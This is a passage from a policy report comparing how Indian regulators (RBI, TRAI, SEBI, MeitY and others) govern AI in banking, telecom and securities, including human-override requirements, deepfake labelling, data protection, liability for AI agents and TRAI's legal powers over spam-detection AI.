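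Under the June draft, if a vendor refused to disclose enough about an AI model, the bank was expected to assess and reduce the resulting risks, for example by limiting what it used the model for. A bank might let the vendor's chatbot answer questions about branch hours but not use it for loan applications. This approach handles opaque models better than either excusing the buyer or banning the product.

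The draft also covered vendors' updates, which could cause a lot of trouble under TRAI's draft because it doesn't define "modification". Each bank would set its own threshold for a "material change", and a change above it would restart validation and approval. Smaller changes would need only a documented impact assessment. Banks could still set the threshold too high, but they would have to write it down before an update arrived, when they were under no pressure to install it.

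#### The power to switch a model off

The final guidance calls for controls that let people intervene in, override, suspend or deactivate an AI system. Human reviewers should look for anomalies in its decisions, and banks should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it came from a computer. Banks should also watch for decision fatigue, since a reviewer who has already approved hundreds of recommendations that day provides little oversight of the next one.

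The June draft used the term "kill-switch". Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that no AI model should run unless the bank could shut it down immediately. The draft was a little less strict, as it listed kill switches among the ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, in a set of "appropriate risk mitigants" that left banks some choice.

The June draft asked banks to plan fallbacks, such as manual checks or a substitute model, for when they switch a model off. Without a fallback, a bank that shut down its fraud model on a payday evening would have to either let every payment through unchecked or hold many legitimate ones. The reports on TRAI's draft don't mention a duty to plan fallbacks.

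#### What customers would learn

The June draft offered customers more than TRAI's did. People using a chatbot or similar tool would learn that it was AI and what its limits were, and could ask to switch to a human. A bank's complaints system would also have to cover the models that customers deal with. Decisions with a large effect on customers would need a higher standard of explanation, although the draft did not clearly require banks to give customers that explanation.

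The provision that a bank "should not use any model that harms consumer" was too broad to give banks much guidance, because any model that decides on loans will eventually refuse someone who would have repaid. EconoTimes does not report whether the final version kept this provision or the rules on chatbots.

### AI agents

The June draft could be criticised for overlooking AI agents, as it mentioned generative AI, "foundational" models and frontier models but not agents. Its definition of a model suits a system that takes in data and produces a result for someone to use. For example, a bank can test a credit-scoring model on 10,000 old applications. An agent that handles late repayments might read a borrower's emails, classify the borrower as in difficulty, offer a new schedule and change the account. Testing individual outputs would miss some of the risk, because each step could look reasonable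 and the outcome could still be wrong.

Parts of the draft would still apply. An agent with a lot of autonomy should fall into a higher tier, and the provisions on human oversight covered automated decisions. The draft also called for access controls and for safeguards where a model connects to outside systems. But it did not call for banks to decide which actions an agent may take alone, cap the money it can move, or keep a record of every step. It also did not address negotiations between a bank's agent and an agent acting for a customer.

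The final guidance does not seem to address the criticism. EconoTimes' account mentions human override and deactivation, which would apply to agents as well as other AI, but no provisions specifically for agents. RBI said that further AI-specific requirements may follow, but gave no timetable. The June draft had said something similar, so RBI evidently expected even before the consultation that it would issue more on AI after this document.

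Other bank regulators have had the same difficulty. Three US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model-risk guidance when they replaced it in April 2026, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has since given its examiners a separate framework that covers agents and includes an illustrative way to sort them by risk (OCC, 2026). RBI included generative AI in its general rules for models, which makes it clear that a bank must manage its chatbot. An advantage of the American approach is that it required regulators to consider agents as a separate subject.

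### SEBI's slower path

SEBI's June 2025 consultation paper proposed principles for the use of AI and machine learning in the securities markets. According to *Governing the AI elephant*, firms would oversee and keep testing their models, check them for fairness, protect data and monitor outside vendors. They would have to tell customers when AI directly affects them, and explain the tool's risks and limits. AI used only inside a firm, for compliance or fraud monitoring, would get lighter rules.

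RBI and TRAI both start from what could go wrong, which seems better than dividing AI by whether customers deal with it, though it leaves more room for dispute. Dividing by customer contact is simpler than assigning risk tiers, because a broker can tell at once which category a chatbot belongs in, but it would misclassify some harmful systems. A fraud monitor would count as an internal tool even though it can freeze an honest investor's account while prices are falling. In telecom, a filter that blocks people's calls could face lighter rules than a chatbot that describes data packs.

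SEBI's work in May 2026 was mostly about security. It issued an advisory on AI tools that find weaknesses in software, which both attackers and defenders can use. Business Standard treats the advisory as operational guidance, unlike the 2025 proposals, because it covers tasks such as patching systems and monitoring vendors. In the same month, SEBI introduced a procedure for reporting cybersecurity incidents, based on a template from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The procedure presumably wouldn't cover an AI model that gives bad advice without any breach of security.

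On 15 November 2026, seventeen months after the consultation paper, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said detailed guidelines on AI would come soon. They would require disclosures, make regulated firms accountable, and keep critical decisions under human supervision, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets, focus on investor* (2026). SEBI has some practical experience with AI, since it uses a tool called Sudarshan to supervise the markets.

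Pandey called the supervisory approach "human-in-the-loop", which would work well for investment advice but not for high-speed trading, as the committee behind the national guidelines had already pointed out. SEBI will have to determine which decisions are critical. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026), published six days after the speech, raised another open question about who pays when an algorithm gives an investor bad advice. Making the broker accountable establishes whom SEBI should pursue, but that alone does not get the investor's money back, particularly if the advice was reasonable at the time and the market then fell.

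### The insurance regulator

*Governing the AI elephant* reports that the insurance regulator set up a seven-member group in June 2026 to study how insurers are adopting AI, write an ethical governance framework and assess the risks of frontier models. RBI was at roughly the same stage in December 2024, when it appointed the FREE-AI committee. RBI needed two more years to reach final guidance, but the insurance group can copy much of RBI's work.

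### How the three compare

The table compares TRAI's draft with RBI's guidance and SEBI's plans. For RBI, it uses the June draft where reports on the final version don't cover a point.

| | TRAI | RBI | SEBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, 30 October 2026 | Final, 3 December 2026 | Consultation in June 2025; guidelines promised "soon" in November 2026 |
| Legal form | Guidelines | Guidance; the June draft said "should" and gave way to RBI's Directions | Guidelines planned |
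| Risk classes | High, medium and low, with few reported consequences | Tiers that decide approval and, in the June draft, validation and monitoring | Lighter rules proposed for AI used only inside a firm |
| Board role | Approves the AI policy and the governance committee | Approves the framework; its risk committee approves high-risk models | None reported |
| Vendor accountability | Operator answers for vendors' AI | Bank answers for vendors' models and must have them independently validated | Firm answers for AI it uses and would monitor vendors |
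| Human oversight | Staff monitor systems and can step in | People can override, suspend or deactivate AI | Human supervision of critical decisions |
| Incident reporting | Critical and high-severity AI incidents go to TRAI | No duty to report to RBI in the June draft | Procedure for cybersecurity incidents; none reported for AI |

All three hold a company responsible for the AI it uses, regardless of who built it, and call for people to be able to intervene. None requires a company to get the regulator's permission before launching a system.

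RBI's 2024 draft was a binding order about one kind of model. Its June 2026 draft covered all models but was only advisory, and any binding Direction that conflicted with it would take precedence. The difference may matter less to banks because they depend on RBI for their licences. DSCI's brief told its members that they could shape the final framework "before it is enforced", a phrase more often used for binding rules than for optional advice.

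A group that owns both a payments bank and a mobile network would face different requirements from RBI and TRAI. Suppose a vendor sells both companies the same fraud model. The bank arranges its own validation and, if it rates the model as high-risk, sends the report to the board's risk committee for approval. The operator runs its own assessments and has an officer sign them. A few months later, the vendor changes the model and it starts to flag people who have recently replaced a SIM card, so the bank holds 3,000 legitimate payments and the operator blocks 3,000 legitimate numbers.

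RBI's rules seem more likely to prevent this, since an independent validator would have reviewed the change if the bank had classed it as material. TRAI's rules would do more to bring the failure to the regulator's attention, because the operator would have to report the incident to TRAI if it graded it as high or critical. Under RBI's June draft, the bank would discuss it internally. RBI's own committee had recommended incident reporting and designed a form for it, so it is surprising that RBI left it out of the June draft. RBI may be saving it for the later AI rules.

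### Where the likeness comes from

TRAI says its draft implements the national guidelines, but the main structure of RBI's framework predates them. RBI's 2024 draft already had the board-approved policy, the inventory, independent validation and accountability for vendors' models, before either the national guidelines or the FREE-AI committee existed. The June 2026 draft cites RBI's own strategy and never mentions the national guidelines. EconoTimes reports that the final version refers back to the 2024 draft and to FREE-AI.

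RBI's structure comes from bank rules on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or treat people badly because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Regulators issued guidance on this risk long before chatbots. RBI's guidance on credit models dated from 2002, and the US guidance that regulators replaced this April dated from 2011. The OCC's new framework for examiners has mostly the same components as RBI's, including risk classification, human oversight, vendor risk and independent challenge.

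TRAI seems to have borrowed from the same tradition, probably by way of RBI. RBI's June draft told banks to judge a model's materiality by its significance to their business processes, its impact on their financial and operational outcomes, and its implications for consumers. TRAI's October draft told operators to consider an AI system's importance to the network and its services, its effect on their financial and operational results, and its effect on consumers. Apart from the change from business processes to the network, the two lists are nearly identical. The two regulators could have settled on a board-approved policy independently, since such policies are common, but the similarity between these lists is less likely to be a coincidence.

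RBI's drafts on model risk do not include incident reporting, but both the FREE-AI report and the national guidelines call for it. Incident reporting is therefore the clearest case of a duty in TRAI's draft that India's recent AI policy, rather than older bank rules, could have shaped. The national guidelines also gave TRAI a reason to act and principles to cite.

The method comes from banking and suits some systems better than others. A bank can back-test a loan model because it knows within a few years which borrowers repaid. An operator can check a traffic forecast the same day. A spam filter is much harder to check this way because the operator rarely finds out whether a blocked call came from a fraudster or a legitimate caller. Banks have a similar problem, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. To test its filter, an operator would need to let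 through a random sample of suspect calls, with a warning, or phone some of the blocked callers. The rules for banks don't include tests like these, but TRAI could require them.

RBI could also rely on existing institutions. Large banks have risk committees, internal auditors and staff who test models, and inspectors check their work. Jio and Airtel can build something similar, but most hospitals and coaching centres that buy AI systems cannot, even if a regulator later copies the rules for them.

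## AI uses that no sector regulator covers

Two sets of rules apply to AI in every industry. MeitY's IT Rules have covered realistic AI-made pictures, video and sound since February 2026, and the data protection law will impose its main duties from May 2027. Neither deals with whether an AI system makes good decisions. A recruitment agency that uses software to reject applicants therefore has almost no AI rules to follow, although being turned down for a job can hurt someone more than having a phone number blocked.

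### Labels and deadlines for AI-made media

The IT Rules set conditions that intermediaries must meet to keep their legal immunity for other people's content. MeitY notified an AI amendment to the rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

The amendment covers images, video and sound made or altered by computer so that they pass for a real person or event, but it does not cover text. The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), applied more widely, to any artificial information that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which could have included a chatbot's written answers. It also required a label across at least 10% of every AI-made picture. According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026* (2026), the final version requires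 a clear label on visual content, an audible notice before sound and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the tool or the content.

Services that offer tools for making such content must take reasonable technical steps to stop users from making anything unlawful, and label the rest. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made, check the answer by technical means, and label AI-made content before publishing it.

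Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government. They have two hours after a complaint about nudity or impersonation, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. That is very little time to work out whether an embarrassing video is fake. The amendment also lets platforms keep their immunity when they remove content under the rules, so a cautious platform will probably remove some genuine videos too.

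A platform that breaks the rules loses its immunity under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, and can then be liable for what its users post. This threat is serious for a video site with millions of uploads a day, but much weaker for a chatbot company, which probably never had immunity for its chatbot's own answers.

In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government whether chatbots counted as intermediaries, and raised the idea of separate guidelines for systems that write their own content. The minister of state for IT, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depended on the service and what it did, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). His reply, as reported, did not promise separate guidelines.

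MeitY may soon have a quicker way to regulate chatbots, at least those that count as intermediaries. A second draft amendment, published in March 2026 and revised in April, would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories or risk losing their immunity. A March 2024 advisory asked platforms not to permit bias or discrimination and to warn users that AI output can be wrong. A similar advisory under the new rule would be binding, even for text. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that in August the ministry was considering bringing in this part of the draft separately. The drawback is that MeitY could then add duties by issuing an advisory, perhaps without a public consultation like the one that preceded the labelling rules.

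### Data protection from May 2027

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 applies to any organisation that decides why and how to use people's digital personal data. The government published the rules needed to apply it only in November 2025, and is bringing the Act into force in stages.

The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect at once. Rules for "consent managers", services that let people give and withdraw permission, were due in November 2026. The core duties, individuals' rights and the penalties follow in May 2027, according to Mondaq's *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime*. So an operator or bank that mishandles data in an AI system today does not yet face penalties under this Act, though it may under older rules.

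From then on, organisations will have to tell people what data they collect, obtain informed consent, keep the data secure and report breaches. Organisations that the government designates as "Significant Data Fiduciaries" must also audit their algorithms and assess the impact of their data use, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. These audits are the closest thing in Indian law to a general duty to test AI, but the government is unlikely to designate a recruitment agency with 30 employees.

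The Board will decide cases and impose penalties. It has four members, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* notes, which is few for a law that covers most companies in the country. It will also do little about unfair decisions. A company could get every applicant's consent, store their CVs securely and delete them on time, and still use a hiring filter that rejects nearly everyone from one district.

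### Six uses of AI

The table shows who could act on six uses of AI. A dash means that no body has a clear power or no clear duty exists. TRAI's entries depend on its draft guidelines, and the data protection entries apply from May 2027.

| Use | Sector regulator | Bodies that cover all sectors | Duty to test before use | Direct power over the model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom traffic manager | TRAI, under its draft guidelines and quality-of-service rules; DoT, through authorisations | Data Protection Board, if the system uses personal records | Yes, in TRAI's draft | – |
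| Bank's credit model | RBI, through its guidance and its power to license banks | Data Protection Board | Yes, in RBI's guidance | – |
| Hiring filter | – | Data Protection Board; courts, under laws against discrimination | – | – |
| General-purpose chatbot | – | MeitY, if it is an intermediary; the consumer protection authority, for misleading claims; Data Protection Board | – | Partial, if the maker runs the chatbot itself |
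| Deepfake video | – | MeitY, through the IT Rules; police, under the IT Act and criminal code | No test, but tools must try to block unlawful content | Partial, if the maker offers the tool online |
| Model sold in several sectors | RBI, SEBI and TRAI, each for its own companies | Data Protection Board | Depends on the buyer | – |

The hiring filter has the most gaps in coverage. The laws that the national guidelines list against discriminatory hiring tools all concern disability, transgender people, wages or caste. The list is illustrative, but it includes no law on religion, age or home region. These laws also help mainly after the harm is done. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot compare it with 5,000 others. The employer's records might show a pattern, but no regulator is responsible for requesting them.

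Chatbots are a gap for a different reason. Suppose a chatbot tells a farmer to use ten times the right dose of a pesticide. The labelling rules don't apply to the answer because it is text. If the company advertised its chatbot as a farming expert, the consumer protection authority could order corrective advertising or a penalty. But consumer law mostly protects people who pay for a service, so a farmer who used a free chatbot might have no claim under it for the lost crop. The farmer could still sue for negligence, but that would be slow and expensive.

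Deepfakes are covered much better, even without a sector regulator. Police can pursue the person who made the video, the platform has a deadline to remove it, and the company that supplied the tool should have labelled it. Coverage is weakest when someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, because no online service is there to block the request or add a label. A large platform would then have to rely on the uploader to admit that the video is fake, or on its own detection software.

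The law that applies to an AI model sold in several sectors depends on who buys it. SEBI has the firmest rule. Since February 2025, according to AZB & Partners, its regulations have made the firms it regulates fully responsible for AI they build or buy, and liable to investors for the results of relying on it. SEBI's AI guidelines are still only planned. If a broker, a bank, a mobile operator and a recruiter all buy the same fraud model, the broker has a binding regulation to follow, the bank has guidance, the operator has a draft, and the recruiter has no rule specific to AI.

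The Competition Commission of India covers all four companies, but only for harm to competition. In March 2026 it advised companies to carry out voluntary audits of their own AI systems and to disclose when AI affects prices, rankings or eligibility. The commission could look into a pricing model that led rival shops to raise prices together, but it would be unlikely to look into a hiring model that treated older applicants unfairly.

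Some fields without a sector regulator are still getting rules. In June 2026, the Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts and tribunals. They would ban AI from deciding cases or scoring defendants for bail, and would require annual audits, a register of systems and a manual fallback. In healthcare, the Indian Council of Medical Research has ethical guidelines that call for bias audits and independent review. The Supreme Court can set rules for courts because it heads the court system, but private recruiters have no equivalent body above them.

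### The developer behind the user

The last column of the table is nearly empty because India's sector regulators oversee companies by industry, and making AI models is not one of those industries. TRAI and RBI can hold an operator or a bank responsible for a bad model, but neither can order the developer to fix it. The developer faces pressure only from its customers, who may complain, demand better contracts or stop buying.

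This works well enough when the customer is large and finds the fault. Suppose a bank's testers find that a fraud model wrongly flags people who have recently moved house. The bank insists on a correction, and the developer makes a separate version for it. The operator and the recruiter keep using the old version, because the developer has no clear duty to tell them about the fault. RBI could warn TRAI if the bank reported the problem, but neither regulator has a list of the model's buyers.

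The data protection law has a similar limit. If the developer only processes applicants' records on the recruiter's instructions, the recruiter has most of the duties. A developer that collects personal data to train a model probably has its own duties, but the committee behind the national guidelines said it was still unclear how far the law exempts training on publicly available data.

Foreign developers can be hard to hold accountable even in court. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. OpenAI argued, among other things, that the court lacks jurisdiction because the company has no physical presence in India and keeps its servers abroad. AZB & Partners still listed the case as pending in July 2026, more than nineteen months after ANI filed it. The case is about copyright, but a developer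 could make the same argument if someone sued over a harmful output, and few rejected job applicants could keep contesting it for that long.

Better records of what AI products contain would help buyers. In July 2025 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines that include an "AI bill of materials", in effect a list of an AI product's parts. A company that heard about a fault in a widely used model could then check which of its products contained that model. The guidelines are voluntary, although AZB & Partners reports that they are influencing what buyers ask for. Requiring the lists in government contracts would be an easy way to make them more common.

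### What contracts and existing law can do

On 30 October 2026, the day TRAI published its draft, the industry body DSCI released a guide to liability for AI agents. The guide explains how existing legal doctrines apply to agents that act on their own and contain parts from several vendors, and maps where responsibility lies among the companies involved, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). It proposes no new standards. DSCI calls it a live discussion paper and plans to update it with industry comments.

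An agent makes the upstream problem worse because it can act before anyone checks its output. Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an agent that a Bengaluru software firm built on a foreign company's language model. The foreign company updates the model overnight, and by morning the agent has paid 600 customers their 2,000-rupee refunds twice, costing the shop 1.2 million rupees.

The shop would start with its contract with the software firm. If the contract required tests after every update, or a cap on what the agent could pay out in a night, the shop has a good claim. The software firm would then look at its own contract with the foreign company, which may well consist of standard terms that limit liability to a small amount. The shop has no contract with the foreign company, so it would probably have to argue negligence by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care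 over the update.

Lawyers have suggested ways to assign liability in such cases. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *India's AI Governance Regime*, describes a principle that assigns liability to whoever controls the system. In the refund example, the foreign company controlled the update, the software firm controlled how the agent used the model, and the shop controlled how much money the agent could access, so all three might share the loss. Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law* recommends settling the roles of the developer and the user in advance, which is sensible because they will find it harder to agree after something has gone wrong.

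A guide like DSCI's is useful to companies about to sign a contract. It could lead more buyers to ask developers for notice of updates, access to logs and shared liability, and developers may accept these terms more readily once they are common. In many industries, such terms would do part of what RBI's vendor rules do for banks.

DSCI's approach fills much of the gap for companies but rather little of it for the public. Contracts protect the people who sign them, and the rejected job applicant has no contract with the developer and usually none with the employer. The shop can also easily prove its loss from its bank statement, while the applicant would have to prove that a fair system would have given them the job. And if the shop and its vendor settle privately, no one else learns about the faulty update.

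### Whether amendments can close the gaps

The government replies that it can close such gaps one at a time by amending existing laws. Parliament could deal with much of the upstream problem without a general AI law or a new authority if it clarified the Information Technology Act, as the committee behind the national guidelines asked, and set out each company's duties and liability.

The deepfake rules are the best evidence for this view. MeitY went from a first draft to rules in force in about four months, and in that time it dropped the clumsy 10% label and narrowed the definition. Few AI laws have taken effect as quickly. Less than six weeks after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed further changes to the labels. This shows how flexible the method is, but it must be frustrating for the companies that had just built the first version.

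MeitY could move that quickly because the Information Technology Act already let it make rules for intermediaries. It has no such power over hiring filters, and only Parliament can change who is liable under the Act. Legislation has moved much more slowly. The planned Digital India Act has been a draft since 2023, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The data protection law's main duties will take effect almost four years after Parliament passed it. Nearly nine months after the committee asked for clarity on how the law classifies AI systems, the minister still said that the classification of chatbots depends on the circumstances.

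The committee also suggested that some voluntary measures could later become mandatory, with sector regulators enforcing them. This would strengthen the rules for AI uses whose rows in the table are already fairly full, but it wouldn't help with the hiring filter unless the government also gave some body the job of enforcing the rules on employers.

One good piece of evidence that amendments work would be a published review of legal gaps that names a body responsible for uses such as hiring, followed by a change in the law. After May 2027, the Data Protection Board's first decisions will show whether it will examine how an algorithm uses people's data or only whether the company collected it properly. The deepfake rules are easier to check, because researchers could upload 1,000 harmless AI-made videos without declaring them and count how many the platforms label.

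The hardest test of relying on amendments to existing laws is whether someone harmed by AI outside the regulated sectors can get a remedy in a reasonable time. If a rejected job applicant could complain to a public body, have it inspect the hiring filter and get an answer within a few months, the case for a general AI law would be much weaker. The amendments would not be keeping up if a recruiter were still rejecting people with the same faulty model after a bank had made the developer fix it.

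## Whether TRAI's guidelines would bind operators

TRAI's guidelines would probably not bind operators by themselves, even in final form. TRAI could use its existing powers to make some of the duties binding, most easily the duty to report serious failures. Its legal authority to impose much of the rest would be stronger with DoT's help.

### What the press calls mandatory

TRAI drafted the reporting duty with "shall", but that word creates a legal duty only if TRAI has the power to impose one and uses it. The proposals won't necessarily bind operators once the consultation ends, although Free Press Journal suggested they would by writing that they "have not yet become binding requirements". Its headline used the word "Mandatory", and Business Standard wrote that the framework "mandates" board-approved policies. Both are fair accounts of the draft's wording.

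Neither report names a section of the TRAI Act as the legal basis for the draft, and neither does the official statement as Prokerala carried it. TRAI's stated aim of implementing the national guidelines doesn't make the draft binding, because those guidelines have no legal force themselves.

TRAI is usually explicit when it means to bind. TRAI's *Direction* (2026), a February order on AI spam detection, cites the relevant sections of the Act in its subject line. Eleven days earlier, TRAI (2026) used "hereby directs" just to settle which of two operators should update a routing record. Since TRAI issued a formal order even on that, it probably chose the word "guidelines" for AI on purpose.

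### TRAI's powers, section by section

Section 11 of the TRAI Act lists the regulator's functions. Section 11(1)(a) covers advice to the government, and Section 11(1)(b) covers matters that TRAI handles itself, including whether operators comply with their licences, how their networks connect, and what quality of service they provide. The Act dates from 1997, and the list does not mention AI.

Section 12 lets TRAI order any operator, in writing, to supply information about its affairs. TRAI can also appoint people to investigate and have its officers inspect the operator's records. It could therefore already demand a list of every operator's AI systems, with or without guidelines. But it can't use these powers to obtain a document that doesn't exist, so an operator that has never written an AI policy could give TRAI only an explanation.

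Section 13 lets TRAI issue directions, but only on the matters in clause (b). Violating a direction is an offence under section 29. The fine is up to 100,000 rupees for a first offence and 200,000 for a repeat, plus up to 200,000 for each day the violation continues. TRAI can't impose this fine itself. It has to file a complaint, and a magistrate decides. The fine would be very small for a company the size of Jio, though a conviction might matter to it.

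Section 36 lets TRAI make regulations to carry out the purposes of the Act. In a 2013 case involving the state-owned operator BSNL, the Supreme Court read this power broadly and did not confine it to the matters in section 11. So it is less likely that TRAI chose guidelines because it lacked the power to regulate AI. Regulations can also carry their own charges, which TRAI calls "financial disincentives". Under the February 2025 amendment to the spam rules, an operator that misreports the amount of spam is charged 200,000 rupees the first time, rising to 1 million rupees from the third time onward.

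The draft's duties fit these powers unevenly.

| Duty in the draft | Power that fits best | How good the fit looks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents to TRAI | Section 12, information | Good |
| Testing and overseeing software that runs the network | Section 13, as a matter of service quality | Fairly good |
| Checking spam filters for wrongly flagged callers | Section 13 or 36, alongside the spam rules | Fairly good |
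| Board-approved AI policy and a safety committee | Section 36, regulations | Arguable |
| Officer's approval of a billing chatbot | Section 36, regulations | Weak, unless TRAI ties it to standards for customer service |

Suppose TRAI finalises the guidelines as they stand and an operator never sets up the safety committee. TRAI could write to the company, then use section 12 to demand an explanation. To compel the operator to act, it would have to issue a direction and show that an AI committee is a matter of service quality or licence compliance. The operator could appeal to the telecom tribunal, TDSAT, and would have a reasonable argument that a committee is neither. TRAI could ask a magistrate for a fine only if the direction stood and the operator still refused. It might well decide that this is too much work over a committee that need only review the systems once a year.

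An operator that hid a serious outage caused by AI would be in a much worse position. TRAI already has powers over information and service quality, and it would have good reason to use them.

### One rupee for a dropped call

TRAI's power to make regulations also has limits. The best-known case on them is *Cellular Operators Association of India v. TRAI*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2016.

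In October 2015, after complaints across the country about dropped calls, TRAI amended its consumer-protection regulations to require operators, from January 2016, to credit callers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. COAI and several operators challenged the rule in court. The Delhi High Court upheld it, but the Supreme Court struck it down.

The court's main objection was that the rule made operators pay even when they were not at fault. TRAI's quality standard allowed a network to drop up to 2% of calls, so an operator could meet the standard and still have to pay. TRAI had also published a technical paper that attributed an average of about 37% of dropped calls to causes on the customer's side. The court found the rule arbitrary, beyond TRAI's powers under the Act, and in breach of the operators' constitutional rights to equal treatment and to carry on a business. It also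 faulted TRAI for not properly addressing the operators' objections, since the Act requires TRAI to act transparently.

TRAI continued to regulate dropped calls after the judgment. In 2017 it introduced charges for operators whose networks missed its limits, which avoids penalising a company that has met the standard. TRAI now also requires rebates for outages of more than 24 hours. This is another kind of compensation rule, but it covers a failure that is large and easy to verify.

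The AI rule most vulnerable to the judgment is one that TRAI has not proposed, an automatic payment for every wrongly blocked call. The draft would make operators accountable for the results of AI "irrespective" of who developed it. If TRAI enforced that through such payments, operators would say that they were again paying for other people's faults, this time their vendors'. The argument would be weaker than in 2016, because an operator can choose its vendors and switch a model off, but it cannot stop a customer from walking into a basement during a call. Even so, a payment for every error would be hard to justify, because no filter is perfect.

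A safer rule would set a limit on wrongly blocked numbers, say one in 10,000 of those the filter checks, and charge only operators that exceeded it. TRAI would need evidence for the limit and a published answer to the companies that objected to it, and it has neither yet. The incident records in the draft would be a sensible place to start collecting the evidence.

Duties to test systems and keep records are much easier to defend in court, because an operator can always comply with them, but they do less to help a customer whose phone has stopped working. TRAI's loss in the 2016 case on dropped calls may be part of the reason it wrote such a procedural draft, although RBI's rules are just as procedural and RBI was not involved in that case.

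### What DoT could add

The Telecommunications Act 2023 leaves the strongest powers with the central government. Under section 3, which TRAI (2025) reproduces, anyone who wants to provide telecom services or run a network must get an authorisation from the government, on terms it prescribes. The wording does not exclude a term on AI.

An AI condition in an authorisation would carry much heavier consequences than a TRAI direction. The Act sets penalties of up to 50 million rupees for the most serious breaches of an authorisation, 500 times the maximum for a first offence under section 29 of the TRAI Act. The government can also suspend or revoke the authorisation. It would be very unlikely to revoke Jio's for lacking a committee, but a small provider might be less confident of keeping its own.

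A condition would also strengthen TRAI, which may issue directions on whether operators comply with their licences. If DoT wrote AI duties into an authorisation, TRAI could order a company to set up its committee without arguing that committees affect call quality. DoT might need only one sentence, requiring operators to follow TRAI's AI guidelines as amended from time to time.

That sentence would let TRAI add duties that bind operators simply by revising the guidelines, without putting the additions before Parliament as it must with a regulation. The draft IT Rules amendment on MeitY's advisories, which AZB & Partners describes, raises the same problem. A better condition would list the few duties that matter most and leave the rest as advice.

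The process can be slow. DoT asked TRAI in June 2024 for advice on the terms of the new service authorisations. TRAI answered that September, DoT sent some of the advice back, and TRAI replied in February 2025, according to a TRAI press release (2025). JSA's *Telecommunications Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 DoT had opened an online portal for companies to apply for authorisations or move over from their old licences. Setting up the whole system took about two years. Adding one condition to it should take less time, but DoT has given no public sign that it wants to.

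Section 3(6) of the 2023 Act entitles operators on old licences to continue on their existing terms for as long as the licence lasts, as TRAI noted in its August 2025 response. A new condition in the authorisations would therefore not bind operators that had not moved to them. DoT could probably bind them too, because its standard licence lets it change the terms in the public interest, though this would take more paperwork and might lead to a lawsuit.

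Unlike TRAI, DoT could also set standards for telecom equipment, including its manufacture, import and sale, under Section 19 of the 2023 Act. TRAI's draft leaves out equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson, but the government could put duties on them through a standard for AI built into network equipment. TEC would be the natural body to write that standard.

### Spam rules that do bind

TRAI's rules on spam (officially "unsolicited commercial communication", or UCC) show what binding AI duties look like, and TRAI has been tightening them quickly. By early 2026 it had concluded that its 2023 order to deploy AI spam detection was not enough, because operators used the results only to warn the people receiving the calls, which did not stop the spammers. Khaitan & Co's *TRAI Direction on AI & ML for UCC* (2026) reports that about 85% of spam complaints concerned telemarketers who had never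 registered.

The direction of 27 February 2026 required operators to act on numbers their AI systems flag as suspected spam, and gave them 30 days to comply. When a system flags a number, the operator receiving the call has two hours to tell the operator that issued the number. The issuing operator must notify the caller and check the caller's identity documents. If the systems flag five or more numbers belonging to the same sender within ten days, operators must start action against that sender, with more severe action for each repetition.

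TRAI based the direction on section 13 and on two items listed in section 11, licence compliance and quality of service. This was fairly easy to justify because a regulation on spam already existed and the AI was a way to enforce it. There is no similar regulation to support a duty to classify chatbots.

After operators objected to earlier proposals, TRAI's direction did not explicitly require them to block flagged numbers, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform*. Two weeks later, TRAI published the draft amendment, under which flagged callers would be cut off even if nobody had complained, PSU Watch reported. The amendment would also write the use of AI detection into the regulations, according to DSCI (2026). Operators had helped bring this about by telling the public how well their AI detected spam, as Telangana Today (2026)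 noted.

The amendment appears to be still pending. Comments closed on 19 April, according to TRAI's *Consultation on Draft Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026), and the releases TRAI listed between 5 October and 9 November include no final version. By 9 November the spam draft was almost eight months old. TRAI moved faster on its consumer complaints rules, publishing a draft in May 2026 and the final version on 2 November, just under six months later. The delay may mean that TRAI is reconsidering disconnection, or only that many companies submitted comments.

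#### Who gets flagged by mistake

Khaitan & Co thinks the direction answers the operators' worry about false alarms, because two operators must coordinate and action requires repeated flags. This helps a person with one or two numbers much more than it helps a large business, because the threshold is a fixed count.

If each legitimate phone number had a hypothetical 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in any ten days, a delivery company with 500 numbers could expect five false flags in that time. If the errors were independent, the company would reach the threshold in more than half of all ten-day periods. A shop with 20 numbers would almost never reach it.

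The errors are unlikely to be independent, which makes things worse for smaller firms. The detection systems measure how many calls a number makes, how fast, to how many different people and for how long. Every rider at a delivery company makes dozens of short calls a day to strangers, so if the model mistakes one rider for a spammer, it will probably mistake the others too. Even a firm with 20 riders could reach five flags in an afternoon. A threshold based on the share of a sender's numbers that are flagged would help the large company but would not solve the problem of related errors, which requires someone to check what the business does.

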